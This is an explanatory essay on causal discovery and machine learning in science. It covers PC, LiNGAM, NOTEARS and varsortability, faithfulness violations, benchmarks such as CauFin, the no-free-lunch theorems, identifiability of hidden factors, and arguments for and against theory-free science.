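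Shohei Shimizu and colleagues based an algorithm on this asymmetry in 2006 and called its model LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. A later version, DirectLiNGAM, first looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals when each of the others is regressed on it. This variable has no causes among the rest, so it goes first in the causal order. The algorithm removes its influence from the other variables and repeats the search. Once it has the full order, it regresses each variable on the earlier ones to find its direct causes.

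LiNGAM can thus return a single graph where PC returns a class, but it assumes linear relations, non-normal noise and no hidden common causes. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) lists other assumptions that make the graph identifiable, such as all relations being nonlinear with additive noise, or all being linear with normal noise of equal variance for every variable. Exact ties like the one between exercise and mood are therefore the exception, but near-ties matter too. In simulations by Kugler and colleagues, DirectLiNGAM got worse as the noise approached a normal distribution, and they know of no theory of how much data it needs for a given departure from normality.

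### When two effects cancel

Faithfulness fails if two effects cancel. Suppose doctors give sicker patients a higher dose of a drug that works. Let X₁ be the severity of the illness, X₂ the dose and X₃ the symptoms a week later, with

X₁ = N₁

X₂ = X₁ + N₂

X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃,

where the three noises are independent and normal with variance 1. Substituting gives X₂ = N₁ + N₂ and X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, so dose and symptoms are independent. Patients on higher doses are sicker, which raises their symptoms, but the drug lowers the symptoms by exactly as much.

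PC therefore deletes the edge between dose and symptoms. It keeps the other two edges, because severity has a correlation of 0.71 with dose and 0.58 with symptoms, and both get stronger when PC holds the third variable fixed. Since dose and symptoms were independent without holding severity fixed, PC treats severity as a collider and returns

dose → severity ← symptoms.

The graph is missing the edge from dose to symptoms, and both of its arrows point the wrong way. It implies that changing the dose would change the severity of the illness but not the symptoms. In fact, one more unit of the drug lowers symptoms by one unit and has no effect on severity, which was measured beforehand. More data would not help, because the true correlation between dose and symptoms is zero.

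PC should have returned three edges without arrows. The true graph connects every pair of variables, so it implies no independences, and the six possible causal orders are equivalent.

Faltenbacher and colleagues give a nearly identical example and show that nobody could detect the error from PC's own results. They score an output by the share of its independence tests that agree with the final graph, and in this example the score is a perfect 1 even though the graph is wrong. The score often does reveal a problem, though. It is 0.92 on a car data set often used to demonstrate PC, so either a test went wrong or the process doesn't fit PC's assumptions. One wrong test can cause many errors in the graph, since PC may use a single mistaken collider to orient a long chain of other edges.

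According to *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003), the most common defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero. In the drug example, cancellation requires the coefficient of the dose to be exactly −1, which has probability zero if coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution. The defence is weaker where a person or device adjusts one variable to offset another, because the adjustment is meant to produce a cancellation. For example, a doctor may raise the dose until the symptoms are back to normal, and a thermostat adjusts the heating to keep a room's temperature steady.

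The failure also depends on the noise being normally distributed. Kugler and colleagues analyse the same three equations with non-normal noise, and find that dose and symptoms are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. A test that can detect dependence other than correlation would keep the edge between them.

### Cancellations that are only approximate

Even if exact cancellation never happens, near-cancellation can cause PC to make errors, because a test on a finite sample cannot distinguish zero from a very small number. If the coefficient of the dose is −0.99 instead of −1, the process is faithful, but the correlation between dose and symptoms is only about 0.008. Detecting this correlation even half the time at the usual 5% level takes about 58,000 patients. With a coefficient of −0.999, it takes 5.8 million. In smaller samples, PC will usually return the same wrong graph as before.

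To rule out such cases, researchers assume strong faithfulness: every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero must be larger than some threshold λ. Uhler and colleagues asked how many processes meet this condition. For the three-variable graph, with noises of variance 1, they write each covariance as a polynomial in the coefficients. If a₁₂ is the effect of X₁ on X₂, and so on, then

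cov(X₂, X₃) = a₁₂²a₂₃ + a₁₂a₁₃ + a₂₃.

In the drug example this is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The coefficients that make the polynomial zero form a curved surface in the space of all coefficients. A surface has no volume, so exact cancellation has probability zero. But the region near the surface, where the correlation is below λ, has volume, and every correlation adds another surface. With ten variables there are 45 pairs, each with 256 sets of other variables to hold fixed, which makes 11,520 correlations.

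Uhler and colleagues drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1. They found that a large share of processes violate strong faithfulness even with ten variables, two neighbours per variable on average and λ = 0.01, and that this share grows with the number of variables and edges. Correlations as small as 0.01 usually go undetected in samples of fewer than about 38,000. Uhler and colleagues conclude that these violations set fundamental limits for PC, and possibly for other methods that test partial correlations.

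Newer methods fit neural networks instead of testing correlations, but Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Since Faithfulness Fails* that the problem remains. They simulated nonlinear processes and estimated how many were strongly faithful. With six variables and an average of one neighbour per variable, about half were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03 and 20% at λ = 0.1.

They then tested four neural methods on random graphs, using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported edges that are right with the share of true edges found. A perfect score is 1. The methods scored between 0.60 and 0.85 with five variables, between 0.52 and 0.61 with ten, and between 0.23 and 0.73 with thirty. On average, the four methods made more errors on processes with smaller λ. Increasing the sample size to as many as 8,000 observations did not consistently improve the results, and the best method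 on large samples stopped improving at about 800.

To find out whether poor searching was to blame, Olko and colleagues built a method that scores every possible graph instead of searching. For five variables, they trained separate networks for every possible set of parents. Out of 90 simulated processes, the method recovered the right equivalence class for 26 with 250 observations, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. Their call for a new paradigm goes further than their evidence, which comes from one family of random graphs with randomly generated functions. Real processes may have more or fewer near-cancellations.

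### Benchmarks that give away the causal order

Some methods have done much better on simulated data than these limits suggest. The best known, NOTEARS (2018), adjusts the coefficients of all possible edges at once to minimise squared error, subject to a condition that rules out loops. On linear data it often recovered nearly the whole graph, including the direction of the edges, even when the noise was normally distributed.

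Reisach and colleagues found out why. Suppose A has variance 1 and B is A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. NOTEARS counts the variance of a variable without parents as error. The graph A → B then has a total error of 1 + 1 = 2. The graph B → A has a total error of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, where 0.5 is the error left after predicting A from B. NOTEARS selects the graph with the lower error, which here is the correct one. If A is instead recorded in a unit ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100. The error of A → B rises to 100 + 1 = 101, and that of B → A to 2 + 50 = 52. NOTEARS now selects the wrong graph, although only the unit of A has changed.

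The correct graph is usually easier to find in simulated data because an effect accumulates the variance of its causes. Reisach and colleagues measure this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, which used settings similar to common ones. They built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it, and it did as well as the leading methods. When they rescaled every variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS and a similar method called GOLEM no longer found the true graph or even its equivalence class.

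In real data the units are usually arbitrary, so the variances may not indicate the causal order. Even when variables share units, variance doesn't necessarily increase from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues mention a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

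Yi and colleagues tested 12 algorithms under eight violations of their assumptions, in more than 70,000 experiments on simulated data. Methods like NOTEARS performed well under every violation except changes of scale. Part of this robustness may come from how the data were simulated. The linear simulations drew coefficients from the same range as the earlier benchmarks and gave every variable noise of the same variance, so the variables' variances probably revealed the causal order.

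### What a guarantee of consistency promises

Many causal discovery methods are provably pointwise consistent. For any fixed process that meets the assumptions, the probability of finding the right graph, or the right equivalence class, approaches one as the sample grows. This guarantee does not specify how large the sample must be. PC is pointwise consistent, yet the sample it requires has no upper limit. Changing one coefficient in the drug example from −0.99 to −0.999 raises the required sample from tens of thousands to millions.

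Uniform consistency would be more useful, because a single sample size would then be enough for every process in the class. But James Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that no method can achieve it under faithfulness alone. Assuming strong faithfulness makes it possible, but excludes the many processes that Uhler and colleagues counted.

Kugler and colleagues add that pointwise consistency is very easy to obtain. A developer can run any procedure alongside an older method that is pointwise consistent and return whichever graph scores better on fit and simplicity. The combination is pointwise consistent even if the new procedure is useless. They argue that researchers have stayed close to older search methods because they want simple proofs, although newer methods that search more broadly perform better.

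A method can also score best on a benchmark when its assumptions are false. FLOP is a search method designed for normal noise, and it tries to find only the equivalence class. Kugler and colleagues compared it with DirectLiNGAM on random graphs of 50 variables with 1,000 observations and non-normal noise, the conditions DirectLiNGAM was designed for. When FLOP could not orient an edge, they had it choose at random from the class. FLOP still came closer to the true graph, because random graphs of this kind contain many colliders and so have small equivalence classes, which left little to guess.

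DirectLiNGAM did better than FLOP on chains of 50 variables without colliders, reversing the earlier result. FLOP found the right edges but had to guess their directions. It also got much worse as the random graphs became denser. A researcher could therefore make either method win by choosing the graphs.

Attempts to build a neutral benchmark run into the same difficulty. Rescaling the variables during a simulation hides the causal order, but it also shrinks the effects, which brings the process closer to violating faithfulness. Kugler and colleagues suspect that nobody can remove such artefacts completely. They want developers to vary each assumption gradually and report where a method fails. Their experiments cover only simulated linear processes without hidden common causes, and they expect the problems to be worse in harder settings.

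### A test on company records

Tests on real data are rare because researchers seldom know the true graph. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, built a test called CauFin from the filings of 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters. It records 71 types of corporate action, such as taking on debt or replacing a director, and 11 items from the financial statements, such as revenue and equity. Three annotators judged whether each type of action affects each item directly, meaning through no other recorded variable. They labelled 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct. The score is based on these 651 pairs and excludes another 130 that were uncertain.

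The main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen direct pair higher than a randomly chosen pair that is not direct. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Jonnalagedda and colleagues compare only pairs that share the same action, because common actions are easier to study than rare ones.

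A high value can still be misleading because some items have many more direct causes than others. Ranking each pair by how often the annotators linked its item to other actions gives 0.860 without using any company data. The team therefore added two checks. The first moves each company's actions to the wrong dates, at least five quarters away, repeats the analysis, and reports how much better the method does with the right dates. The second ranks actions only against other actions for the same item.

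| Method | AUROC within action | Gain over wrong dates | AUROC within item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| Longitudinal LiNGAM | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+, a relative of PC | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |
| Linear Granger test | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD, a neural method | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
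| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

Cross-correlation correlates an action with an item one to four quarters later and averages the result over companies. It does not separate direct from indirect effects, which the six discovery methods are designed to do. It still did best on every measure, though its lead is less certain within items, where its interval overlaps with those of some discovery methods.

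The results are poor partly because many actions are rare. To find out how many occurrences are needed to detect an effect, the team added an artificial effect of known size to the real figures for randomly chosen company-quarters and counted how often a simple statistical test detected it. The test detected an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation 47% of the time with 200 occurrences and 80% of the time with about 752. Of the 71 actions, 40 occur less often than that, and 132 of the 222 direct pairs involve one of them. Real effects are probably harder to detect than the artificial ones, because real actions are concentrated in fewer companies.

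The effects of actions are also hard to separate, because the typical action shares its quarter with another one 89% of the time. A few extreme values dominate the financial figures. Even after the team trimmed them, the top 1% of rows accounted for 27% to 76% of the sum of squares, depending on the item.

Another experiment supplied the test with each item's parents from the experts' graph, which a discovery method normally has to find for itself. If the graph is right and the usual assumptions hold, then fixing those parents should remove the item's association with every action that is not a direct cause. When the team tried this for items such as revenue and cash flow, the AUROC fell from 0.647 to 0.533, and most of the associations that should have disappeared were still there. The graph may lack some parents, there may be a hidden common cause, or the tests may be inadequate. Jonnalagedda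 and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the task impossible.

They also warn that the labels are expert judgements about accounting, not results of experiments. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a method failed. PCMCI+ and another method, SVAR-RFCI, were too slow to tune, so the team limited them to holding at most two variables fixed at a time in their main search for edges. Raising this limit did not improve the results. SVAR-RFCI is missing from the table because it returns a different kind of graph. It drew no arrows for any of the direct pairs. For every method in the table, the team chose the best settings using the same labels it used for scoring, so the scores are upper limits.

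The wind tunnel that Juan Gamella and colleagues described in 2025 avoids the problem of doubtful labels, because its builders know which parts affect which. The causal discovery algorithm PCMCI+ did about as well as random guessing on data from the tunnel. Faltenbacher and colleagues think this may be partly because all edges on which the algorithm gave contradictory results were dropped.

### Combining algorithms with outside knowledge

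Some researchers respond to these results by no longer trying to work from data alone. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) observe that no algorithm is clearly the best. They run eight, let them vote on each edge, and consult an expert, which may be a language model, where the algorithms disagree. The algorithms are used mainly to find edges and the expert to orient them. On clean data, this method had a significantly better F1 score than a version of PC in 18 of 26 settings. These tests used a simulated expert that looked up the true graph and answered correctly in a fixed share of cases.

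Knowing the order of the variables in time can be enough to remove the problem of faithfulness, as Uhler and colleagues point out for their three-variable example. In the drug example, severity comes before dose, and dose before symptoms. Regressing symptoms on severity and dose, with the same data that led PC to the wrong graph, then gives coefficients of about 2 and −1, the true effects.

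## The case that nothing is discovered without assumptions

In the drug example, PC returned a wrong graph however many patients it had, and one fact from outside the data, the order of events, was enough to get the effects right. People disagree about whether discovery always needs such facts. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that it does not. He wrote that companies like Google, which have grown up with abundant data, "don't have to settle for models at all". Google ranked web pages by counting the links that pointed to them, without a theory of what makes a page good. He expected scientists to work the same way. They would stop framing hypotheses, run algorithms over enormous data sets and accept the correlations they found.

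The argument has some force, because scientists use theory partly to fill the gaps between observations and should need less of it when there are fewer gaps. The idea also appears outside magazines. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, quotes a 2019 report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the standard use of machine learning in science as searching a large data set for patterns, without considering where the data came from or what scientists already know about the system.

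Anderson's opponents hold that data alone cannot establish anything beyond what was observed. One of their arguments is about cases nobody has observed yet. The other is about mechanisms, and it applies even when the observations are complete.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems for learning from labelled examples in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose someone has tried six of the eight kinds and disliked them all. Four of the 256 rules agree with these six labels, and they differ only on the two untried kinds, here called G and H.

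| Rule | G | H | Accuracy of guessing "not tasty" for both | Accuracy of guessing "not tasty" for G, "tasty" for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tasty | not tasty | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | not tasty | tasty | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | tasty | not tasty | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | tasty | tasty | 0% | 50% |
| Average | | | 50% | 50% |

Every other pair of guesses also averages 50%, and the same count works for any six labels. So, averaged over all the rules that remain possible, no learner does better on unseen cases than a coin toss. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By this reasoning, using cross-validation to pick the model with the smallest error is no more justified than using it to pick the model with the largest error.

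Even very large datasets have gaps. Thirty yes-or-no variables allow about a billion cases. Sixty allow about 10¹⁸, and even Google will have seen almost none of those.

The weak point is that the averaging gives the four rules equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the six known bowls carry no information about the other two. Critics quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald called this the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that anyone who uses a learning algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the equal weights and has not done so.

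They keep a weaker conclusion, which needs no averaging. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Under rule 4, for example, a learner that guesses "not tasty" for both bowls is wrong twice, while one that guesses "tasty" for both is right twice.

### The reply from simplicity

A small change to the oatmeal example shows how much depends on which rules are likely. Eight of the 256 rules are very simple: every bowl is tasty, no bowl is, or taste depends on one feature, such as being hot. Suppose half of all kitchens follow one of these eight rules, each equally often, and the other half decide every label by coin toss. A given set of six labels that fits a simple rule has a probability of 1/8 in a simple kitchen and 1/64 in a coin-toss kitchen. A diner who sees such labels should therefore be 8/9 sure that the kitchen is simple.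 Applying the simple rule to the untried bowls will then be right in

8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × ½ = 94%

of cases. If all kitchens tossed coins, the same learner with the same six labels would be right in 50%. Wolpert gives a general formula of this kind in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where performance depends on how well the learner matches the functions that actually occur.

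In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems tend to be simple, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Random labels can rarely be compressed. Fewer than one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. To test real labels, they trained neural networks to predict them, then counted the bits needed to store each network together with corrections for its mistakes. On most of the data sets, this took far less space than storing the labels directly. Real labels are therefore very unlike random draws from all possible functions.

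The learners are also biased toward simplicity. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it. Even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences. The team also turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and advertising clicks, into images with one pixel per variable. A small network designed for photographs predicted the labels well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

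Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple functions can work in many fields, and that people should not use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against automating science. They also calculate that if an analyst used cross-validation with 20,000 held-out cases to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's error on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out cases.

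This is a good answer to the claim that the theorems require a specially designed algorithm for every problem. But it replaces the assumption that all functions are equally likely with the assumption that simple ones are more likely. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can generalise only if it favours structured data in advance. Their evidence that the world is structured comes from data sets people have already collected, so extending it to new ones is itself an inference from past to future.

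Preferring simpler processes also doesn't help when the rivals are equally simple. In the exercise-and-mood example, swapping X and Y turns process A into process B. Their programs are the same length, but an intervention that increases exercise would improve mood only under A.

### Algorithms that take a model as input

The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that inferences from past to future assume nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this assumption from experience without arguing in a circle. Many readers see the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of his argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think both discussions make the mistake of concluding that, because every inference needs some assumption, a single assumption must support them all. The assumptions can instead be specific to a field, such as an epidemiologist's assumptions about incubation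 periods or an astronomer's about orbits.

They apply this to algorithms by distinguishing those that take only data from those that also take a model. Take a procedure that receives a list of F candidate functions and n training cases, and returns the function with the fewest errors on those cases. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, its expected error on new cases exceeds that of the best function on the list by at most

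√(ln F / 2n).

With a million functions and 10,000 cases, this is 2.6 percentage points. A procedure that returned the function with the most errors would come equally close to the worst function on the list. The ordinary procedure is therefore better justified than its opposite, whatever process generated the data. This conclusion does not contradict the theorems.

The guarantee is relative to the list, so even the best function on it may still be poor. When SINDy's library lacked x/(1 + x), for example, the algorithm could only return a cubic. The user must defend the list with knowledge of the subject or with earlier inferences, which rest on assumptions of their own. Tracing those assumptions back eventually leads to Hume's problem of induction, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to solve.

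They also admit that deep neural networks fit this account poorly, because the method and the model are hard to separate. A researcher can read SINDy's library and notice that a term is missing. A network is also biased toward some functions, but there is no comparable list to check.

### Causes seen only through proxies

The no-free-lunch theorems would no longer matter if an analyst had seen every possible bowl of oatmeal, but McCormick's argument would still apply because it concerns what lies behind the observations. Scientists rarely observe the causes they care about, so they measure proxies, which are variables that stand in for those causes. Gregor Mendel recorded the shape and colour of peas, not the hereditary factors that produced those traits. A complete account of such data has to describe both how the hidden causes behave and how measurement turns them into records. McCormick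 asks how many such accounts fit the same observations exactly.

Suppose a questionnaire measures mood with scores from 0 to 3. On one account, the score is the mood itself. On a rival account, the score is the base-2 logarithm of mood, so scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for moods of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Two people in one town score 0 and 3, and two people in another both score 2. On the first account, average mood is 1.5 in the first town and 2 in the second, so the second town is happier. On the rival account, the averages are 4.5 and 4, so the first town is happier. Both accounts give every possible set of scores the same probability, so no number of completed questionnaires will favour either.

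McCormick's Proposition 1 generalises this to a case that ought to be easy, where each hidden cause has its own group of measurements that depend on nothing else and determine the cause exactly. Even then, the data fix each cause only up to a one-to-one relabelling like the one above, and don't show which cause should have which name. Proposition 2 extends the result to noisy measurement. If scores scatter by a point around their proper value, both accounts can include the same scatter and still imply identical data.

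Taken alone, these two propositions describe a fairly mild problem. The two accounts of mood make the same predictions about the scores people will give after any particular treatment. They differ only on quantities that depend on the scale, such as average mood or the effect of one more unit of mood. McCormick accepts that mechanisms that give the same answer to a question are equivalent for that question.

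The more serious rivals disagree about what an intervention would do, as processes A and B do. McCormick's historical example is the foul-air theory of disease. Smells, damp and sewage predicted outbreaks, but germs thrived in the same places, so the germ theory explained the same observations. More records of smells and deaths could not have shown which theory was right. Scientists had to compare people who drank from different water sources, and later to isolate the microbes in a laboratory.

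### Why more variables can make matters worse

Recording more variables, as Anderson would presumably have advised, doesn't always help, because extra variables often move together, and then many functions fit equally well. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have always been equal. The formulas y = x₁, y = x₂ and y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ make identical predictions on all such data. If someone sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, the formulas predict 1, 0 and 3 respectively.

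McCormick proves a general version. If the data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible values, a flexible function can change outside that slice without affecting its fit. Data with many variables usually lie on such a slice, because the variables are correlated and because of how people selected and measured the cases. The space also grows quickly with each added variable. Splitting each of 20 variables into high and low gives about a million combinations, and 30 variables give about a billion, most of them with no observations.

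He illustrates this with a simulation of 20 variables in which x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁. The outcome is sin(x₁) + 0.1x₂ plus a little noise. He trained ten neural networks, eight random forests and four boosted-tree models on the same data. Their squared errors on held-out data were between about 0.003 and 0.005, of which noise accounts for 0.0025. He then moved x₂ from −3 to 3 and kept the other variables fixed. This change raises the true outcome by 0.6, but the models' predictions diverged widely.

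Measuring more variables sometimes helps. In process C, measuring people's general health made the effect of exercise identifiable. A new variable helps identify the mechanism if rival mechanisms make different predictions about it. A twentieth variable that is correlated with the other nineteen rarely helps in this way, though Breiman was right that it may still improve predictions.

### Mendel's peas without the crosses

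McCormick's main example simulates one of Mendel's experiments. Crossing a pure line of round, yellow peas with a pure line of wrinkled, green ones gives hybrids that are all round and yellow. Crossing the hybrids with each other gives round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this by hereditary factors that separate and recombine. A deliberately naive rival model ignores heredity and decides each pea's shape and color with two weighted coin tosses, with a ¾ chance of being round and a ¾ chance of being yellow. It predicts the same ratio, since ¾ × ¾ = 9/16 and so on.

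The two explanations make different predictions for a testcross, in which a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled-green plant. Mendel's theory predicts that each of the four types will make up a quarter of the offspring. The coin tosses still give 9/16 round and yellow.

McCormick trained 60 neural networks, which differed only in their random settings, to predict offspring from the parents' appearance. After training on 6,000 offspring of hybrids crossed with each other, the most accurate networks predicted, on average, a nearly 50% chance that a testcross would produce a round-yellow pea. He then trained networks on four kinds of cross, including the testcross, with 1,200 offspring from each and a label for the kind of cross. Their average predictions for the four types of pea from a testcross were between 24% and 26%. The most accurate networks also agreed more closely with one another. The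 sum of the absolute differences between a network's four probabilities and the group's mean probabilities fell, on average, from 0.095 to 0.029.

The labels matter because appearance does not reveal ancestry. A pure round-yellow plant looks like a hybrid, but when crossed with a wrinkled-green plant it has only round-yellow offspring. Still, the setup of the comparison favors McCormick. All the parents in the first data set looked alike, so the networks trained on it could not learn how parents matter, whereas the second group was trained on testcrosses. The example shows that relevant experiments help, but not how much a label contributes by itself.

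### Objections to McCormick

One objection is that analysts can already handle such uncertainty by training many models and reporting how much they differ. McCormick agrees that this is useful when it reveals disagreements, but it measures only uncertainty about predictions. In the exercise-and-mood example, a thousand accurate predictors would all forecast a mood of 1.2 and show no uncertainty about the health programme.

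Others expect larger data sets to select the true mechanism. McCormick thinks this is partly right, because large collections often include new places, new instruments or accidental experiments. In his view, these provide the identifying information that more data of the old kind cannot, and researchers should say so and test it.

He argues that preferring the simplest explanation is an assumption like any other. An analyst who relies on it should state how they measure simplicity, which rival explanations it rules out, and what evidence could show that the choice was wrong. He accepts that much good science excludes some explanations or narrows an effect to a range without identifying a mechanism. His standard applies to claims of having found a general mechanism, whether they come from researchers or from language models that turn many possible explanations into one fluent story.

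McCormick's thesis is hard to refute partly because he counts anything that makes a mechanism identifiable as "identifying structure", including a short list of candidate equations, non-normal noise or a change of environment. That makes it nearly true by definition that nobody identifies a mechanism without such structure. Supporters of equation discovery and causal discovery could accept this and argue that the structure they need is modest and often present. They disagree with McCormick about how often it is present, and his propositions can't settle that.

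### Recovering hidden factors from observations

Some researchers hope that algorithms can find the hidden causes of data. A photograph of a room depends on a few factors, such as the position of a lamp and the colour of a wall, and an algorithm might recover these from the pixels. Independent component analysis, or ICA, attempts this by assuming that the factors are independent. If the data are weighted sums of the factors, and at most one factor is normally distributed, ICA recovers the factors up to their order and scale.

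The method fails if the factors can combine in any smooth, reversible way. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; fuller treatment in 1999) showed that there are then infinitely many solutions. In the exercise and mood example, we can calculate each person's mood percentile among people who exercise exactly as much. This percentile is independent of exercise by construction, so exercise and the mood percentile are two independent factors that together reproduce the data perfectly. The same is true of mood and the percentile of exercise among people with the same mood. These two solutions correspond to processes A and B. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, because any observed variable could count as a hidden factor.

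Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one factor. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal factors, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, so they can generate anything that z₁ and z₂ can, with the same probabilities. A representation that separates z₁ from z₂ mixes u₁ with u₂, and we can't tell from the photographs which pair is real. The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors, whatever their distributions.

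Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this theorem does not rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that the theorem does not account for, and that some methods may naturally settle on the right solution. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without some labelled factors.

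Since then, researchers have found several conditions that make the factors recoverable. The most common is an extra observed variable, such as the time or the experimental condition, that changes how the factors behave. Suppose the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4 in the afternoon and z₂ stays the same. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, so it rises from 0 in the morning to 1.5 in the afternoon. An algorithm that requires the factors to be independent at both times can therefore rule out u₁ and u₂. If the extra variable changes the factors' behaviour in enough different ways, the factors become identifiable up to their order and a relabelling of each one, the same ambiguity that remained in McCormick's Proposition 1.

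Another approach restricts how the factors combine. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) reviews methods that assume, for example, that each factor affects only some of the measurements. One of these methods needs neither an extra variable nor independent factors. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), researchers have to add structure to regain identifiability. They may also need a lot of data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) reports that two leading methods that use an extra variable have guarantees only as the sample size grows without limit, which gives little guidance to a user with 5,000 photographs.

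### The theory-free ideal

Andrews, a philosopher of science, objects to Anderson's claim without relying on a theorem. Andrews uses the term "theory-free ideal" for the belief that science should reduce or eliminate the influence of theory, and that machine learning makes this possible. Theory here includes any prior knowledge or conception of the subject, not only equations. Andrews argues that machine learning generalises from examples, which requires first deciding what counts as another example of the same thing.

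On this view, much of the theory enters before training starts. People decide which variables to record and how finely. They also define the labels, and experts may disagree about them, as the CauFin annotators often did. Choosing a loss function, which measures how bad each error is, requires a judgment about what matters. That is why biologists argued over squared error in the gene perturbation studies.

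Andrews's example of success is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers gave it related sequences from other species, because two positions that tend to change together in evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. They trained it on known structures and wrote loss functions that penalised wrongly oriented parts and impossible chemical bonds. McCormick also considers AlphaFold a success that depended on this kind of built-in knowledge.

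Studies of gene activity in single cells provide the contrasting example. Researchers often compress thousands of measurements per cell into a two-dimensional plot, then treat the clusters in it as groups of cells. Supporters recommend this as data-driven. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it in 2021 on data with a known shape, the plot hid the shape and showed groups that did not exist. Chari and Pachter recommend deciding in advance which feature to study and how to measure similarity between cells.

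These two cases don't isolate the effect of theory. AlphaFold's designers could check its predictions against known structures, and independent assessors tested it on structures it had not seen. The cell pictures usually have no known answer to check them against. A project with little theory and a good test might also succeed, as Breiman's forests did at recognising letters.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, take a position between Andrews and Anderson. They argue that people can build and train a model with little theory of the field where it will be used, but need such theory to apply the model and interpret its results. The network that Goldblum and colleagues trained on flight delays fits this description, since its design came from photography and contained nothing about aviation.

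Andrews denies that inferences lie on a scale from theory-driven to data-driven, because every inference needs both. Every inference may need some theory, but the amount can still vary. With Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues' method for finding formulas, a user who has less prior knowledge of the formula can partly make up for it with more observations. But more observations can't replace an assumption about direction when choosing between processes A and B, so an analyst without that assumption needs an experiment.

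## Does accurate prediction show that the process has been found?

Breiman believed that the more accurately a model predicts, the more people can trust what it indicates about the mechanism. The best argument for this is that a model with the wrong mechanism should fail somewhere, so every test it passes makes its mechanism more credible. Astronomers have used this reasoning successfully. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus drifted from the path they had calculated with Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the drift, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position.

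Bayes' rule gives the value of a passed test. For two rival mechanisms,

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the result under the first) / (probability of the result under the second).

Suppose a gardener repeats Mendel's testcross, and 5 of the 20 offspring are round and yellow. Mendel's theory gives each pea a probability of 1/4 of being round and yellow, and the coin-toss model gives it 9/16. The ratio is

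(1/4 ÷ 9/16)⁵ × (3/4 ÷ 7/16)¹⁵ ≈ 56,

so these 20 peas multiply the odds in Mendel's favour by 56. Six thousand offspring of hybrids crossed with each other multiply them by exactly 1, because both models predict the same 9:3:3:1 ratio.

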